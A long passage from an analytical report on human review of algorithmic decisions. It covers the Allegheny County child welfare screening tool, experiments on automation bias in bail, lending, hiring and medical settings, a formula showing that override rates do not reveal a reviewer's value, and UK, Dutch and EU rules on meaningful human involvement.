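The main finding held after the correction. The gap would still have been more than twice as large if the tool had decided alone. The interviews suggest that this was because staff considered the whole report and discounted records they thought irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who looked at criminal records only for signs of drug abuse. In her view, a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A model that adds points for old prison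 records will raise the scores of any group that the police and courts have treated more harshly.

The accuracy result did not hold in the corrected data. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the staff were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the staff were right slightly more often, at 50.4% against 48.4% for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure was also weak, because an investigation can affect whether a child enters foster care.

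The comparison of racial gaps has limits too. The county never let the tool decide alone, so the size of the tool's gap depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. They chose 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the staff ordered. That no longer holds in the corrected data, where 58% of children scored at least 15 but staff screened in fewer than half. But in the original analysis, the tool alone produced a larger gap than the staff did at every cutoff the researchers tried. A gap also doesn't prove discrimination, since the children's needs may differ between groups.

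### What the tool did to the staff's own decisions

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff with the tool, but a more practical question for the county was whether staff did better with the tool than without it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterward, that gap shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from the home within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

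This is consistent with the earlier study. Staff with the tool had a smaller racial gap than the tool would have had alone or than staff had without it. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found the improvement mostly among high-risk reports, where an investigation is the default and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already noticed that the rate of investigation rose slightly more for white children among such reports. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from restricting the staff's discretion.

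Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the study's three authors, helped to develop the tool. The study also compares screening decisions before and after 2016 without a comparison group of reports that the tool did not affect, so other changes in the county could have contributed to the results. The researchers checked that the rates for Black and white children had followed similar trends before 2016. For removals, they had a better comparison group, the abuse reports that staff had to investigate whatever the score.

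The corrected data in the table show a drop of only 0.7 points after the tool came into use. The two analyses cover different years, and one counts children while the other counts reports. Nobody has fully reconciled them, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

*Better Together?* (2025) provides some support from a different American child protection agency. In a field experiment, workers who could see a risk score had smaller racial disparities in their decisions to investigate low-risk children, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only about 4% of the children in that agency's cases were Black. The experiment tested the effect of showing workers a score, not what happens when the score is wrong.

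### The Allegheny tool since 2018

In November 2018, the county replaced the first version with one that dropped data on public assistance and added birth records. A third version followed in 2019 and was still the latest in 2026, when Rittenhouse and colleagues described the current rules. Under those rules, if the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, staff see a "high risk" notice without a number. If the score is below 11 and every child is 12 or older, they see a "low risk" notice that recommends no investigation. Staff can reject that recommendation without a supervisor's approval.

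Dropping the public assistance data removed one flow of information that is questionable under contextual integrity. Parents apply for benefits to support their children, and may not apply if doing so could raise a child protection score. Staff could already look up much of the same information before the tool was introduced in 2016, so not every such flow was new. But the score combines the records into a new judgment about the family, and the model still uses data from courts, jails and other county systems.

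Stanford researchers evaluated the first version of the tool for the county in 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the findings, the tool improved accuracy for children whom staff screened in and may have slightly reduced it for those they screened out. It also narrowed the racial gap in investigations while possibly widening the gap in accuracy. The Associated Press later reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool and that the tool might flag parents with disabilities. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a list of press coverage, includes both stories and criticism from the American Civil Liberties Union, but gives no outcome for the department's inquiry.

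### Why the Polish counsellors overruled so much less

In Allegheny County, supervisors screened out 21% of the children with a mandatory flag, according to Cheng and colleagues. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who covered a shorter period, found that staff screened out 34% of flagged reports. Both figures are many times higher than the Polish one, but experiments show that an override rate alone proves little, and the Polish and Allegheny rates also measure different things. A Polish counsellor who disagreed with a likely result could choose other answers, and the disagreement would never appear in the statistics. The Allegheny tool drew on county records, so staff who disagreed usually had to reject the score openly. The Polish interviews confirm that counsellors adjusted answers, though nobody has measured how often.

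Neither group received an explanation of the score, so explanations cannot account for the difference. The American staff did have independent evidence, because they knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, which were still correct when the score was not. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key factor, and both the pattern of their results and interviews with the staff support it. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) also found that staff drew on their knowledge of a family's circumstances when deciding how much to rely on the score. But no study has compared screeners who had access to the records with those who did not.

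A Polish counsellor met the client in person, which might seem even better, but she lacked a clear standard for deciding that a profile was wrong. A screener could ask whether a child was in danger, whereas the ministry had largely invented "employment potential", and the statute said only that support should suit the person's needs. I infer that this may have made it harder to justify a change in writing, but the interviews do not test this.

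The order of work may also have mattered. Allegheny caseworkers made a recommendation before they saw the score, so they had a view of their own to compare it with. Polish counsellors filled in a form and received a proposal. This too is conjecture, because none of the Allegheny studies varied the order.

Lack of time is a more convincing explanation for Poland. A counsellor with five minutes for the whole interview could hardly investigate a doubtful result and write a justification, and the researchers who interviewed counsellors considered workload important. It is less clear that the Allegheny screeners had enough time. De-Arteaga and colleagues list time to inspect the records among the screeners' advantages, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say that screeners may be too busy to review them in detail, and neither study measured how much time they had.

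Training is often suggested as an explanation for the contrast with Poland, because the Allegheny staff had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work with the score already on the screen will judge as independently. The concern is reasonable, but experience alone cannot explain the contrast. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Polish job centre staff had also assessed clients without the software before 2014. They had mostly applied legal categories such as age or long-term unemployment, which may have prepared them less well for judging a profile.

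The Polish evidence best supports the idea that the burden of overruling deters reviewers, since the researchers link the counsellors' reluctance directly to the written justification and the recording of changes. Supervisors in Allegheny County also had to document their reasons for rejecting a mandatory flag, yet they rejected it in a substantial minority of cases. They reviewed every report anyway, though, so the extra work was smaller for them than for a counsellor with a queue of clients and a ministry that might check her reasons.

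The flag probably influenced the Allegheny staff, because they investigated more of the highest-scoring families after its introduction. The studies don't show how much of that increase came from the requirement and how much from the score. An agency could find out by requiring a randomly chosen half of its staff to give written reasons whenever they depart from the software, and comparing their decisions with those of the other half. It would also need to plant known errors in test cases, because staff who overrule the software more often may only be making more mistakes.

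## Experiments on whether people correct automated recommendations

Experimenters can choose which errors to include, whereas the researchers in Allegheny County could study wrong scores only because the software had malfunctioned. Experimenters can also give a recommendation to some people and not others, and compare both groups with the software alone. In most such experiments, people with a recommendation do better than people without one, but they are poor at telling which recommendations to reject.

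### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then both at Harvard, ran several of the early experiments. *Disparate Interactions* (2019) argued that researchers should evaluate a risk score by how it changes human decisions, since a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Green and Chen measured this in two settings in March 2019 for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked 1,156 online participants how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again if released before trial, and another 732 how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people whose outcomes the researchers already knew.

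Participants answered in steps of 10 percentage points. Each answer earned 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 20% therefore scores 0.96 for a borrower who repaid and 0.36 for one who defaulted. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Who predicted | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model's prediction | 0.750 | 0.757 |
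| People who saw the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw the model's prediction and answered again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw the model's prediction and learned the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The model improved people's predictions, but they would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the model's. They could not judge how accurate the model was or how accurate they were. When the predictions were about defendants, participants in three of the five groups that saw the model's prediction relied on it less when it was more accurate.

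The model's influence on participants also depended on the defendant's race. When it rated a defendant as riskier than people otherwise would have, participants moved about half of the way towards its figure for Black defendants and about an eighth of the way for white defendants.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) describes a later experiment that separated estimating a risk from deciding how much risk to accept. Its 2,140 online participants made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government home-improvement loans. Risk scores made their estimates more accurate. But participants deciding on loans also became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. Those deciding on release reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial disparity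 in detention grew by 1.9%. An agency that checked only the accuracy of its staff's predictions would have recorded an improvement in both cases.

### People, systems and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, a system alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

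People with a system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). A bank whose officers decide unaided can therefore expect software to help them. A legislator who wants to add a reviewer to software that already decides needs to compare the combination with the software alone. The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the system (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the system was better (g = −0.54).

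In two tasks from the same research team, people and an automated system together outperformed the system alone only where people were more accurate than the system. The system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In sorting pictures of birds, the system again reached 73%, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. To get from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the system made. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, though they did not test this.

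If they are right, a reviewer helps most where she is better than the system. An organisation also has the least reason to use the system there, unless it wants to save money.

These averages combine experiments with very different results, and most of the tasks had a fixed set of answers. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the system in advance. Their average gain was small and could easily be due to chance.

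### Two reviewers with almost the same override rate

Suppose a system produces N outputs, of which a share e is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong outputs and reverses a share f of the correct ones. She fixes N × e × d outputs and spoils N × (1 − e) × f, so her net contribution is N[ed − (1 − e)f]. Her override rate, ed + (1 − e)f, cannot show whether she helps because it adds her errors to her corrections instead of subtracting them.

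Take 10,000 outputs with an error share of 5%:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors she catches (d) | 30% | 60% |
| Share of correct outputs she reverses (f) | 2% | 1% |
| Errors fixed | 150 | 300 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 190 | 95 |
| Errors left, from 500 at the start | 540 | 295 |
| Override rate | 3.4% | 3.95% |

Reviewer A makes the system worse by 40 cases and Reviewer B improves it by 205, but an auditor who saw only the last row would think they were doing much the same job.

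A reviewer fixes as many outputs as she spoils when f, the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes, equals ed / (1 − e), where e is the system's error rate and d is the share of errors she corrects. This break-even value of f is about 1.6% for Reviewer A and 3.2% for Reviewer B. If a new version made errors in only 1% of cases and Reviewer B worked exactly as before, she would fix 60 outputs and spoil 99. Better software could therefore lead an agency's best reviewer to do more harm than good.

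The formula assumes that each case has one right answer and that a wrongful refusal is no worse than a wrongful approval.

### Discriminatory recommendations in hiring and lending

A discriminatory recommendation is harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because it may look reasonable by itself. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 online participants in the United States, who were not professional recruiters. For each job, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates, two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, had résumés of similar quality, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

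The researchers simulated the recommendations. The moderate version copied or reversed the racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking résumés. The severe version recommended only white candidates or only non-white candidates.

Without any recommendation, participants filling high-status jobs picked mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the recommendations were moderately biased in favour of white candidates and 90% when they were severely biased in their favour. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates, it fell to 9%. Some participants who said the recommendations were poor or unimportant still shifted a long way towards them.

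Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases", according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). This understates how readily participants accepted bias, since they followed even the severe bias about nine times in ten.

But the four serious candidates were about equally good, so nobody who followed the recommendation chose a noticeably worse one. With four minutes and little else to separate the résumés, the recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. The discrimination lay in the pattern across many choices, and each participant saw only four sets of candidates. Even a conscientious recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time has the same problem, so someone has to count the results by group to detect discrimination.

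*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which professionals chose between applicants who really differed. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had first added up numbers, to stand in for performance at work, and played a game in which they could return or keep money that someone had lent them. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of these applicants, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

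One group decided alone, a second saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The third group could see the bias because the screen gave each applicant a separate grade for being male or female. The researchers also told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

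The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed who did well. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those using the fair system showed no gender preference, and those using the generic system favoured men. An override rate of around 45% did not protect the women, though an annual report might present it as vigorous oversight.

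The fair system did not remove bias based on nationality. The preferences that the professionals had stated beforehand influenced their choices as much with either system as without one. The Commission concluded in its summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest one reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they did not find out how their decisions had turned out.

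### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Much of the experimental evidence about trained professionals comes from medicine. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

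These figures give rough values for d and f in the formula. The very experienced readers rejected a little under half of the wrong suggestions and nearly a fifth of the right ones. Over the 40 later mammograms, they would have spoiled about as many ratings as they fixed. The inexperienced readers would have spoiled more than twice as many as they fixed.

Other medical experiments had similar results. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made a correct decision about ten times more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. Trusting the advice is therefore often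 sensible, but people also trust it when it is wrong.

Doctors can also underuse a good system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial of GPT-4, physicians with the model did better on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically outperform the model alone.

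*AI Consilium* also reports that meta-analyses from 2026 find an average benefit over unaided clinicians for several kinds of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies widely, and the underlying studies have a substantial risk of bias. The benefit can also depend on the doctor's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

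The models in the earlier trials are well out of date. Current models probably make fewer errors on tasks like these and outperform unaided doctors by a wider margin. Given the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, a human check would then be less likely to improve the results. However, that pattern comes from older systems and may not hold for ones that can discuss a case.

### Which remedies have worked

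Experiments have measured a modest benefit from having people decide before they see the automated recommendation, and from paying them for accuracy. The evidence for other remedies is mixed or missing.

Explanations are probably the most popular proposal. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor telling people how confident the system was made a significant difference across the experiments in their analysis. In their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen showed one group which features had raised or lowered the model's prediction, and this group did no better than people who saw the prediction alone. But when assessing borrowers, it was the only group that relied more on the model when the model was more accurate. When assessing defendants, people shown the same kind of explanation relied more on the model when it was less accurate.

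Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not restore it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine (*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*) report that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. Some other experiments have found that explanations reduce overreliance. Wilson and colleagues, who review this work, note that the effect often depends on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

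Deciding first produced the best human scores in both of Green and Chen's settings, though the gain over just seeing the model's prediction was only 0.008 with defendants and 0.011 with borrowers. It had a much larger effect on racial bias. When the model's prediction was the higher one, the gap between its influence on predictions about Black and white defendants shrank by about four-fifths. Participants' first answers, given before they saw the model's prediction for that case, were also better than those of people who never saw any predictions, apparently because the participants had learned from the model's earlier predictions.

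However, they had not learned to detect the model's mistakes. They still did not rely on it more when it was more accurate, and across all the groups, people scored higher the more often they matched it. Deciding first therefore seems to make people better at prediction but not much better at review. It also means handling each case twice, which an agency with counsellors as busy as those in Poland might not have time to do.

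A related design, called "evaluative AI", withholds the recommendation and sets out the evidence for and against each possible answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested it with people reporting illegal content online. When the language model made near-miss errors, people lost less accuracy with this design than with a conventional recommendation and explanation. They still chose excessive removals when the model erred by treating too much content as illegal.

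Training has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Green and Chen thought that showing participants the true outcome after each case would train them, but accuracy fell. The outcomes were always yes or no, and many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, which produces a large error when the answer is wrong. Better feedback, such as a monthly summary of how a reviewer's overrides turned out, might work, but this experiment did not test it.

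In the University of Washington study, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status, before they screened résumés. Their choices went against stereotypes about 13% more often. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13% figure is only a trend. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that a language model may help doctors more if they are also trained to use AI.

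Warnings seem to have little effect on whether people follow a system's recommendations. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study knew that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. No group used the generic system without a warning, so people might have followed it more often without one. Courts have nevertheless relied on warnings. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing if it came with a notice about its limitations. This approach depends on judges being able to tell when the limitations matter, which Green and Chen's participants could not do.

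A financial incentive to be right somewhat reduces the harm from wrong advice. In an experiment with 876 people in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points without an incentive and by about 13 with one. The advice also made people much less willing to say that they did not know, and the incentive did not change this. That matters for review because a reviewer who admits she is unsure can ask the applicant or pass the file to a colleague.

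None of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they know that some have been planted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes known-wrong cases, but reports no measured benefit. Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If an agency inserts 200 wrong outputs and the reviewer catches 60, its best estimate of d is 30%, give or take about six percentage points.

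It also needs outputs that it knows to be correct, because f is just as important. If the reviewer reverses 20 of 1,000 such outputs, f is probably between 1% and 3%. Reviewer A's break-even point of 1.6% is within that range, so even after 1,200 test cases the agency could not be sure whether she was doing good or harm. The test is still far more informative than her override rate, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones. The agency would also have to withdraw those errors before they affect anyone.

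### From volunteers to paid staff

Most participants in these experiments were not doing their own jobs. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference by type of participant, which is some reason to think the results apply to professionals too. The radiologists' experience protected them only partly. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

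In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) extends the conclusion to public officials. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight, and found that most research contradicts their assumption that people can provide it. In London, for example, police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green acknowledges that the screeners in Allegheny County are an exception.

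The screeners in that exception had information that many laboratory studies leave out. They had the caller's account and the original records, whereas Green and Chen's participants saw very little beyond the facts that the model used. An experiment that gives people no independent information will underestimate how well reviewers who have some can correct recommendations.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers at a small-business lender who make decisions after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they had collected "soft" information, which does not fit easily into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. However, the lender's profit is a poor measure of whether applicants got a fair decision.

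Other differences make reviewers look better in the laboratory than at work. A volunteer has no queue of clients and no ministry that records each override, and she may pay more attention over 40 cases than over 4,000. Experimenters also plant far more errors than a working system should make. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. At that error rate, Reviewer A would fix 900 outputs out of 10,000 and wrongly change only 140, so she would look very successful in an experiment. When only 5% of outputs are wrong, she introduces more errors than she fixes, and she may also become less alert when errors are rare.

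The experiments therefore show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. They give good reason to expect that staff will miss many errors and that a biased recommendation will shift their choices. An agency has to use its own cases to measure how many errors its staff miss.

### What accuracy leaves out

Green and Chen chose accuracy, reliability and fairness between groups as their standards, and acknowledged that this list was incomplete. They mention procedural justice, which requires, among other things, that people can have a decision corrected. In the hiring, lending and bail experiments, participants judged each case from a file without hearing from the person concerned.

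This affects even the measurement of accuracy. A reviewer who sees only the file of the woman who applied for the €8,000 loan may have no reason to doubt the telephone bill, but one who calls her could learn in a minute that it is not hers. If every reviewer in an experiment has only the same file, the researchers will count the bill as an error that people miss. They would learn more by letting half of the reviewers speak to the applicant and comparing the two groups.

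A hearing may also matter to someone whose result does not change. Suppose the bill is hers after all and the refusal stands. She has still had the chance to give her side and learn the reason from someone who could have decided otherwise. In the formula, her case counts as a correct output that the reviewer left alone, just as if the reviewer had never opened the file. The formula also leaves out the time hearings take. Ten minutes for each of 10,000 people comes to almost 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one employee.

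## Job applications: what makes a review meaningful

Hearing out thousands of applicants takes employers a lot of work in every hiring round, so many let software score or rank the applicants and ask recruiters to make the final choice. Regulators then have to determine whether the recruiters actually made the decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined this in its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*.

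### How 37 employers screened applicants

The ICO looked for employers that probably used automated tools. It searched the web, read customer case studies on the websites of more than ten suppliers, and checked privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. During 2025 it contacted 37 employers from a range of sectors. According to the report's *Introduction*, it met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. The employers took part voluntarily, although the ICO reserved the right to act if it found serious breaches.

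Most of the employers thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO read their documents, watched demonstrations of some of the tools and concluded that 16 employers were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The proportion is a poor guide to British employers in general, because the ICO had picked organisations that seemed likely to use such tools. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals automated rejections entirely.

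The employers mostly used the tools for jobs that attract many applicants, and for graduate or early-career posts where CVs contain little to compare. The report's *Key findings* describe a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places and gives a personality test to everyone who meets the basic requirements. Other tools scored CVs and written answers, rated people on their performance in games, or evaluated the language and tone of a video interview to predict a personality type. The ICO saw no use of biometric data, for example by software that reads emotions from faces. Screening usually came early, before an applicant had dealt with anyone at the company.

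Some employers began their screening with "kill questions", which applicants could answer only with yes or no. The software rejected anyone who lacked, for example, the legal right to work in the UK. The ICO does not regard this as a decision, since the software enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate the applicant. The Article 29 Working Party took a broader view, citing a speeding fine based on a camera image as an example of an automated decision.

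The ICO's position does little harm when the question is about the right to work. It is more doubtful for the other qualifications and skills that employers screened for this way, because an employer can turn almost any preference into a yes-or-no question. Someone with four years and eleven months of experience has to answer no if asked whether she has five years. On the ICO's view, the rules on automated decisions would give her no right to have a person consider whether the missing month matters.

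### Where human involvement fell short

Employers generally told the ICO that human involvement was meaningful because hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select candidates for the next stage. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO writes that it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

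In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and displays the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review everyone, but he starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and had the answers on the same screen.

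Two people who apply for the same job can therefore be in different legal positions. The manager weighs the successful candidate's profile and answers, while software has in effect rejected the other. Binns and Veale warned of this in their article on multi-stage profiling. The ICO concludes that human involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly".

This standard is demanding because employers buy these tools to save their staff from reading every application. The ICO acknowledges this tension and found it most noticeable in rejections.

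The study provides better evidence of what employers could not demonstrate than of what their managers did. It relied on documents and conversations rather than an audit, and it did not examine outcomes, so it identifies no applicant who wrongly lost a job. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had similar evidence about Uber's Risk team and counted the gaps in it against the company. The ICO only made recommendations, so "likely" was a reasonable standard for its findings. A fine would need better proof, such as a log of which applications each manager opened.

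Because the employers believed that people were making the decisions, they also had not told candidates about any automated decisions or set up the safeguards that go with them. Many did let candidates contest a rejection through ordinary procedures. Few had regularly checked their results for bias.

### The ICO's draft test

The ICO set out its test more fully in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK's amended law. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

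- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

These conditions apply to every decision the organisation makes about someone. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases remain solely automated. The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or merely entering the data does not count as involvement.

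One of the ICO's examples resembles the warehouse case. A clocking system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a personnel manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who looked only at the clocking data would not learn about a dentist's appointment, and nothing in the example suggests that she asked. The last condition on the list has the same weakness. It refers to the data behind the decision, so a reviewer could study that data closely and still miss a fact that would have changed her mind.

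The ICO expects more from a review carried out after someone challenges an automated decision. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this "human intervention", to distinguish it from involvement in making the decision. The reviewer has to consider any new evidence from the person as well as the original facts. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. A rejected applicant who complains may therefore get a more thorough review than one whose file a recruiter read before the decision, though the employer may have filled the job before the review is finished.

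The guidance is not yet final. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and its *Technology* list of guidance in preparation gave "Winter 2026" as the publication date. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. It will withdraw the previous version only when the new one is ready, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and plans to use the new guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice. The requirement for active human involvement is less likely to change than the wording, because the ICO's earlier guidance already ruled out a token gesture or rubber stamp.

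### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) published its own guidance on 23 July 2025. Its March draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on regulators' guidelines, scientific literature, a few court decisions and the experience of AP staff. The AP had also discussed the draft with other European authorities.

Public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics responded to the consultation. The AP's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), records that some proposed extra questions for organisations to ask when they set up human review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* adds that respondents wanted the AP to clarify the document's legal status. They also said that some algorithms were virtually impossible to follow, and so not transparent enough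 for a reviewer. Better training for reviewers would not help if nobody can follow the system.

The July version keeps the draft's four parts: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The human part requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This is the main difference from the ICO's list, and it favours the worker who was at the dentist, because a manager who never looked beyond the clocking data would fail the Dutch test.

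The AP's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), mentions the review of online job applications as one use of the guidance. For an employer with a ranking tool, the four headings lead to questions such as these:

- **Human:** Does the recruiter know enough about the job and the tool to disagree with a ranking, and does she look at anything the tool ignored?
- **Technology and design:** Does the screen show the applicant's answers as prominently as the score, and can she see what lowered it?
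- **Process:** Does she read the application before the rejection goes out, with enough time to do it properly?
- **Governance:** Who checks whether her reviews change anything, and who can suspend the tool if they don't?

The headings are useful because they spread responsibility across the organisation. An employer cannot blame a recruiter for following the scores if its dashboard hides the low scorers on page 40. The headings also help explain the Polish job centres. Counsellors there would have done reasonably well under the first heading but badly under the third, because they had so little time.

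The March draft also covered how to check the reviewers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) quotes passages on tracking how often reviewers reject the system's output and on testing them with planted errors. Testing with planted errors is much more informative than tracking rejections.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. A tool that profiles people for these purposes is high-risk even if it performs only a minor task. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or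 reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and will continue to apply after that date.

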